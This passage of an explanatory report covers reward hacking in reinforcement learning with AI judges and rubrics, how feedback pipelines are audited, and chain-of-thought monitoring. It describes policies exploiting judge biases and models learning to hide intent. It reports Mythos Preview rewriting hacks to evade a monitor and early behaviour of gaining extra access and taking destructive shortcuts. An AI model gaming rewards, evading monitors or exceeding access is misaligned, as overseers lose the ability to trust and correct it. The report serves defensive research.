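|---|---|
| Highest exposure | 12 of 12 |
| Highest false-positive rate | 6 of 12 |
| Most frequent in the policy's outputs | 2 of 12 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern exploited had neither the highest frequency nor the highest false-positive rate. The researchers then did six more runs with only two planted patterns each, choosing pairs for which exposure and one of these simpler measures gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in all six. It also predicted when exploitation would begin, since doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the time before it was exploited.

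A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's own answers, compared with 93.3% for the model its developers had built it from. Policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems, but the less accurate one in only one. The extra training had made the judge better on ordinary answers but more likely to accept two of the planted patterns.

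### Why hard problems are riskier

All 12 cases occurred on hard problems. The original model had solved these once or twice in eight attempts, compared with five to seven times for easy problems. GRPO may explain this, because it gives an accepted attempt a larger advantage when the judge rejects most of its group. In these experiments, the advantage for an accepted trick was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

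For training to reinforce a trick, the judge also has to accept it more often than the policy's other attempts. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all attempts, so trick C in the example, accepted 5% of the time, would normally become less common. On easy problems, they accepted almost two thirds, so far fewer tricks would have an advantage. Developers look for tasks of medium difficulty, but the harder of these are dangerous if the judge is exploitable. The hard and easy problems came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference in acceptance rates.

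### What a patch achieves

In four further runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a fixed rule. In two of them, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, which didn't change which pattern the policy exploited because it was exploiting a different one. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited in the original runs. The policy exploited another pattern instead, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. Exposure correctly identified the exploited pattern in three of the four runs.

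Patching the most obvious flaw may achieve little, and even a well-chosen patch may leave the policy to exploit another. A developer can recalculate exposure after each patch and continue until it is low for every known pattern. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became common, though that threshold probably depends on the training settings. A more robust judge worked better than patches. One judge accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

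Exposure predicts only which pattern is exploited first. In three of the six extra runs, the second planted pattern later replaced the first because the judge accepted it more often. Once the first pattern appears in most of a group, using it brings little advantage, and a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can overtake it.

The evidence comes from one small policy, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and patterns the researchers already knew. Planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the six extra ones. Without planting, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. The runs used no KL penalty, so they don't show whether a penalty would have delayed exploitation. The ranking by exposure is well supported in this setting, but the numbers may not apply to large models or long agent tasks.

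The idea of exposure also assumes that the policy finds tricks by chance. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their formulas might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in a real security incident had apparently been trying mainly to understand how their scorer worked.

### When the judge misapplies the rubric

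When a judge grades answers against a rubric, training can exploit either the judge's mistakes or the rubric's omissions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates the two. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. If the training judge had marked a criterion as met and all three models disagreed, the researchers counted it as an error by the judge.

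Before training, false positives made up 10% of the weak judge's verdicts on medical criteria. At regular checkpoints during training, the researchers examined the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. The panel rejected 39% of these verdicts at the first checkpoint and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. The training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off.

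With the strong judge, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of new credits in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak medical judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving. The strong judge was much more expensive to run, which is partly why developers still use weak ones.

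Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. In 36% of the mistakes, they accepted a criterion that the answer met only in part. In 35%, they gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29% they accepted something related but different. For example, a judge could give full credit for "states the fault and when it began" to a letter that tells a landlord the heating is broken but gives no date. Splitting that criterion in two should make the first kind of mistake less likely.

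A developer can get a warning from the policy itself, without a panel. The researchers had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. A higher probability means the policy has absorbed more of what the rubric describes. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. The training reward couldn't be used this way because it was highest at or near the end of every run.

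### When the rubric leaves something out

A stronger judge can't penalise faults that the rubric doesn't mention. After training with the strong medical judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubrics, but the starting model on 78.4% without them. The three models also rated separate qualities on a seven-point scale:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
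| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to things an answer should contain and only 8.6% to checking for errors or unwanted content. It's easy to list the facts a good answer should mention, but impossible to list every false or irrelevant statement an answer might add. During training, the policy's pass rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the criteria for required content but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the checks for errors and unwanted content. Its answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

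The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since the researchers didn't retrain the policy on rubrics with a different balance. They also ran each set-up only once, and the panel may have its own biases when it judges without a rubric. But all three models agreed on the direction of the changes, and the pattern appeared in both subjects. Even with incomplete rubrics, using the strong judge reduced the fall in overall quality by more than half.

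*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes ignoring a random part of the rubric at each training step and grading all attempts at the same task on the same remaining criteria. This is meant to make a fixed template that satisfies the whole rubric less dependable. But it doesn't add criteria the rubric lacks, so if none concerns accuracy, an invented fact still won't lower the score. The researchers who compared the two judges suggest adding criteria for specific faults, changing the weights or updating the rubric during training, but they didn't test any of these.

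### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when a policy starts exploiting them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a test environment in which the researchers choose the bias. One AI judge grades an answer against the rubric, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward if the answer contains a chosen irrelevant feature. The features were certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and the model's praise for its own answer. The researchers can record the two scores separately and see when they diverge.

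They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each feature on two datasets, one of general instructions and one of health questions. In six of the eight cases, the policy learned to exploit the bonus while the rubric score stalled or fell. The researchers suspect that in the other two cases the feature was too rare in that field for the policy to find it in time, which would fit Lyu and colleagues' account.

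Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478. Wang and colleagues compared the starting step with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a good answer had the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer had it.

| Dataset | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | 0.57 | 460 |
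| Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | 1.02 | 68 |

In both datasets, features that were relatively more common in good answers spread earlier, probably because training reinforced them along with the good work. When a feature appeared mostly in poor answers, the rubric score counteracted the bonus. Six cases are too few to establish a general rule, but Hahm and colleagues found a similar effect with their irrelevant word. Exposure doesn't directly capture this effect, because it measures how often a trick appears and gets accepted, regardless of the quality of the rest of the answer.

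Once exploitation had begun, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps in five of the six cases. The exception was the required format, which the model produced only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly, compared with 95% or more for the other features.

Exploitation also damaged the policy's abilities. These are the results for policies trained on health questions:

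| Training reward | HealthBench | WritingBench, a test of writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.8 | 4.5 |
| Rubric score only | 47.4 | 4.1 |
| With bonus for certain words | 44.4 | 4.0 |
| With bonus for blessings | 43.2 | 4.0 |
| With bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 3.3 |

Two of the exploiting policies kept part of the benefit of training, but the one that learned to praise itself ended up worse than the starting model at both health questions and writing. Some of the loss in writing came from the training itself, because the policy trained without a bonus also got worse. On the instruction dataset, all three exploiting policies scored lower than the starting model on a strict test of following instructions. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers, several exploiting policies lost little or nothing. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge preferred answers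 with some of the same features, so the test did not detect the damage.

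## How can a feedback pipeline be audited and repaired?

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar, so OpenAI checked how often it used certain phrases. A safety researcher had come across a few strange metaphors and asked to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how OpenAI traced the habit to one reward. The habit did little harm, but the investigation covers every stage of an audit, from the first symptom to a repair that came too late for the next model.

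### One word, traced to its reward

The first figures didn't look alarming, and OpenAI found the connection to ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality only when GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures even more often. Users could choose this personality, which came with instructions to use language playfully. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its rate per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had picked up the trend from the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

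The instructions could explain why Nerdy mentioned goblins, but not why the mentions increased from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained either word with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

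Comparing outputs for the same task rules out one explanation, that goblins came up more often in easy tasks. But outputs with a goblin may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was supposed to encourage. Deleting the word and scoring the output again would show whether the word itself raised the score. The 76.2% is also a share of datasets and doesn't measure the size of the bonus, although under GRPO even a small bonus matters when attempts otherwise score alike.

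The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of goblins without those instructions grew by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI's explanation is that some rewarded outputs containing goblins became examples for later models to imitate, and those models then used the word more readily. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and too many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This fits the explanation, but OpenAI reports no training run without the reused outputs to confirm it.

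OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never had a Nerdy setting but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so retiring the personality hadn't removed the pattern from the data. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex never to talk about such creatures unless they are clearly relevant, which suppresses the words without changing what the model has learned. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction.

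The audit began because one researcher happened to notice a word. No evaluation score had dropped, just as OpenAI's tests had looked good before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Routinely comparing word frequencies between versions would depend less on luck, but it would also flag many harmless changes. Words are also easier to count than flattery, which a developer needs a judge to recognise, and that judge may have the same bias towards flattery as the reward.

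### People set the standard, AI judges apply it

Stored preference labels are harder to audit than a single reward because a dataset may contain millions of them. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and used a small amount of human work to guide AI judges in judging the rest.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. In each round, people checked one set of labels and AI judges labelled a larger set of pairs. The pipeline trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human-checked ones. For each pair the reward model got wrong, the pipeline sent eight similar unchecked pairs to the AI judges. For each pair it got right with confidence $p$, the pipeline sent $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, so four at 60% confidence and one at 90%. New labels therefore went mainly to the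 kinds of pairs the reward model got wrong or was less confident about. The judges' instructions included similar pairs with their human labels as examples, and several language models contributed to each verdict.

The researchers used the human labels to choose the best version of the reward model, direct the search for new data and instruct the judges. The same labels couldn't also serve as an independent test, so the researchers kept another human-labelled set that had no influence on the process.

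The second stage needed no further human work. The pipeline kept a pair if the current reward model agreed with its existing label and otherwise asked the AI judges to decide. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, filtered the pairs further. About 26 million pairs remained. The weakness of this stage is that a pair isn't reviewed when the reward model agrees with its label, so if the original labels and the reward model both favour long answers, the filter keeps the pairs with that bias.

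The researchers tested the contributions of people and AI in the first round, since repeating the whole process would have taken too long. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges human-labelled examples gained 0.9 points over AI labelling without them. A separate experiment varied the help that people received:

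| What the human labellers had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting reward model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two outputs | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and detailed rules for using them | 74.2 |

Each group of labels covered a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on those sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.4-point gain from plain human labelling is too small to interpret. People helped most when they could check a claim.

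Checking the preference pairs mattered much more than adding more of them. In an early version of the dataset, 12 million additional unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting reward model, while about 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. However, these are benchmark scores, which predict training results unevenly. The AI judges also date from 2025 or earlier, and a stronger judge might achieve more without human examples.

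### Critics and their false alarms

In the Skywork rules, a labeller could consult an AI assistant but had to make the final decision. OpenAI had tried more specialised help in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained to point out errors in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, but reviewers working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone and caught about as many real bugs.

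Suppose 100 of 1,000 code repairs contain a serious bug. A critic flags 80 of these and also wrongly flags 180 (20%) of the 900 good repairs. The reviewer then has 260 warnings to check, of which about 31% are real. Checking the 180 false alarms takes 30 hours at ten minutes each, and if the reviewer believes one in ten of them, the pipeline rejects 18 good repairs. Whether the critic is worth using depends on how easily people can dismiss a false alarm. Reviewers can often check a claimed bug by running the code, but they have no comparable test for a complaint that a letter sounds cold.

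Newer results also support using AI help under human control. The Skywork labellers did best with AI assistants, but they also received search engines and stricter rules at the same time, so the experiment doesn't isolate the assistants' contribution. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the AI agents found fewer broken tasks than the engineers, so a developer who relied on the agents alone would probably have kept some faulty tasks.

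### Correcting the judge's average

People don't have to check every AI label to find out how far the labels are off on average. Suppose an AI judge reviews 10,000 of an agent's answers and approves 80%. The developer draws another 500 answers at random and has both the judge and people review them. The judge approves 78% of these and people approve 70%, so the judge is too generous by 8 points. Subtracting that from the large sample gives 72%. In general,

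$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j-J_j),$$

where $J$ is the judge's verdict and $H$ the human one (1 for approval, 0 for rejection), $N$ is the size of the large sample and $n$ the size of the small one.

The judge approved 78% of the small sample and 80% of the large one, which suggests that the small sample happened to contain slightly worse answers. The correction adjusts for this difference, which the developer would miss by reporting the human figure of 70% alone.

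How much the correction helps depends on how often people and the judge disagree. Human labels alone give a margin of error of 4.0 points. If the judge wrongly approves 10% of the small sample and wrongly rejects 2%, the corrected figure has a margin of 3.1 points. Matching that with human labels alone would take about 860 of them, so the judge reduces the number needed by about 42%, within the 50% limit that Kohli cites. If the judge wrongly approves 18% and wrongly rejects 10%, its approval rate is still 8 points too high, but the margin grows to 4.7 points, which is worse than using human labels alone. Giving the judge less weight in the formula avoids this loss.

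The small sample of human labels has to be random. BAITBENCH's 31 human labels came mostly from difficult cases, so using them for the same subtraction would exaggerate the judges' errors. The sample also has to be recent. Suppose the judge's approval rate was 75% before training, which was 2 points too high, so the corrected rate was 73%. After training, the judge approves 80% of answers, but this is now 8 points too high, so the corrected rate is 72%. The old correction would have given 78%. With 500 human labels at each stage, the one-point fall in the corrected rate is within the margin of error, but the corrected rates don't show the five-point gain that the judge reported.

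This method corrects an average, but it can't repair individual rewards because it doesn't identify which answers the judge got wrong. A developer can make those rewards more accurate by calculating a separate correction for each kind of answer, since a judge that is 8 points too generous overall might be 2 points too generous on short answers and 20 on long ones.

### Remove a doubtful label or reverse it?

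Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 automatic ways of cleaning preference data. Some used GPT-4o or reward models to find labels that looked wrong. Others selected data by qualities such as the complexity of the prompt. The researchers cleaned four datasets with each method, trained Llama 3 8B on the results with DPO and scored its answers with a reward model that had played no part in the cleaning. These are the scores for five of the methods:

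| Cleaning method | Anthropic's 2022 data | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Six reward models vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Six reward models vote, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o judges, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o judges, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

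Removing pairs that a majority of the six reward models disagreed with was the only method of the 13 to improve the score on every dataset. Across all methods and datasets, cleaning beat doing nothing in only 22 of 52 cases. Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare answers from policies trained on the cleaned data with those from a policy trained on the original data. These results look better, but they count ties in favour of cleaning. On PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, one method won or tied 52.5% of comparisons while its average score fell from 6.32 to 3.27.

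Removing flagged labels worked better than reversing them in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. Suppose a method flags 100 labels, of which 60 are wrong and 40 are right. Reversing them corrects 60 and spoils 40, while removing them leaves no errors from that group. Some pairs also have faults that reversal can't correct. The researchers read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product information.

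In the Skywork project, by contrast, adding reversed pairs from the discarded part of the dataset raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6. Skywork drew on human-checked labels for its verdicts, so a larger share of its reversals may have been right. The projects also measured different things, since Skywork scored reward models and the other project scored policies.

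The size of a committee's advantage over a single judge is also uncertain. A single judge has to choose one answer even when both are harmful, and it will keep about half of such pairs by chance. Six models are more likely to split their votes, which removes more of these pairs. But the committee members and the model that did the final scoring are all reward models and may favor similar answers. The committee's benefit also varied between policies. With three of the four other base models, using the committee lowered the score on HelpSteer2, where the vendor and researchers had already filtered the labels heavily.

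Yeh and Li can't tell how many of the removed labels were wrong, because no dataset records the true answer for every pair. They suggest building a dataset with partly verified labels. Until then, a developer can have people check a random sample of the removed pairs. This would also show whether cleaning mostly removes mistakes or the preferences of a minority.

### Evidence kept out of the reward

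A score becomes less trustworthy each time a developer uses it to make a decision. Suppose 20 versions of a policy are equally good, and a judge's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring version will appear about 1.9 points better than average. If the developer reports that score, part of the apparent improvement is luck. The developer can avoid this by reporting a score from a second judge, or from a new sample of human labels, that wasn't used to choose the version.

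Anthropic describes a stricter separation in its 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview. The company keeps its monitoring and audits out of training, much as researchers set aside a test set. When an audit finds a problem, developers reproduce it in a small separate test, which they use to develop a remedy. The training data for the remedy comes from a third source. This reduces the risk that the model merely learns to pass the audit, but doesn't eliminate it, since the audit still determines which problems the developers work on. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that selecting against observed reward hacking may leave behaviour that is harder to observe.

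A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is useful for audits if the reward ignores it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the reasoning can contain information that training discourages in outputs, such as an intent to misbehave. An agent that bought the wrong train ticket may leave the mistake out of its summary but mention it in its reasoning. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers found that GPT-4o was much better at spotting reward hacking in coding tasks when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions and outputs.

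Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good can destroy this advantage. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that such rewards may improve performance for a while but don't remove all misbehaviour, and can teach a model to hide its intent. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's training guidelines of 29 September 2026 accordingly recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders.

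The rule is easy to break by accident. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected tasks involved graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed Mythos Preview's reasoning but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down.

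Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that a few hours of checking would have exposed the error in the earlier models. It suggests reading exactly what the reward function receives in 100 random episodes. If 8% of episodes have the fault, the chance of missing it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. But an earlier, separate fault affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so reading 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. For such rare faults, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in an attempt and checks whether the reward changes.

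Even if the code is correct, the reward may still put pressure on the model's reasoning. A Redwood researcher guesses that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do mainly because they don't strongly distinguish between reasoning and output, so rewards for the output shape both. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model describes its reasoning completely. If a model's reasoning mentions a trick, that is a good reason to investigate, but finding no mention of one is only weak evidence that the model behaved well.

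### Before, during and after training

Anthropic checks its training tasks for loopholes before a run. It found and fixed many, but it also trained on some faulty tasks that the check missed, and it hasn't measured how many such faults the check catches. As a second safeguard, an AI monitor reads attempts during training. When Anthropic tested a key part of this monitor on examples of known reward hacks, that part detected about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm.

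The misses included attempts that did only the graded part of a task and a wrong answer stated so confidently that an AI judge accepted it. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts that the monitor had reliably caught. With one attempt, no rewrite fell below the threshold for a serious alarm. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's explanations, about 40% of the hacks fell below it. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train the model against this monitor, but the test gives a rough idea of what could happen if a developer used the monitor as a reward.

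| When | Check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Compare 100 rewards with human judgments | A fault in 1% of outputs, more than a third of the time |
| Before | Try empty answers, planted errors and known tricks, and estimate their exposure | Tricks nobody has thought of |
| Before | Change only the reasoning and see whether the reward moves | Tasks that developers add later without repeating the test |
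| During | Compare rewards for outputs with and without a feature that is spreading | Habits that are hard to recognise or count |
| During | Collect fresh human labels on random outputs | Rare failures and errors that labellers share |
| During | Monitor actions and reasoning | Unfinished work that looks complete, and intentions the model doesn't write down |
| After | Use new judges and a new human sample | Mistakes common to all the judges, and harm that takes time to appear |
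| After | Try the model in limited real use | Situations that the trial doesn't include |

A monitor is of little use if nobody acts on its alerts or if an agent can alter its records. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing transcripts where nobody can change them, and having serious alerts call a person and automatically pause the run. A monitor that catches nearly everything will also produce false alarms, so developers have to account for them when setting the threshold for a pause.

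Anthropic's staff discovered Mythos Preview's most worrying early behaviour while using the model for complex work, not through the company's evaluations. Anthropic responded by adding tasks that penalise an agent for giving itself more access or taking destructive shortcuts. It deliberately didn't copy the situations where the problems had appeared, so that it could use them to test whether the improvement generalised.
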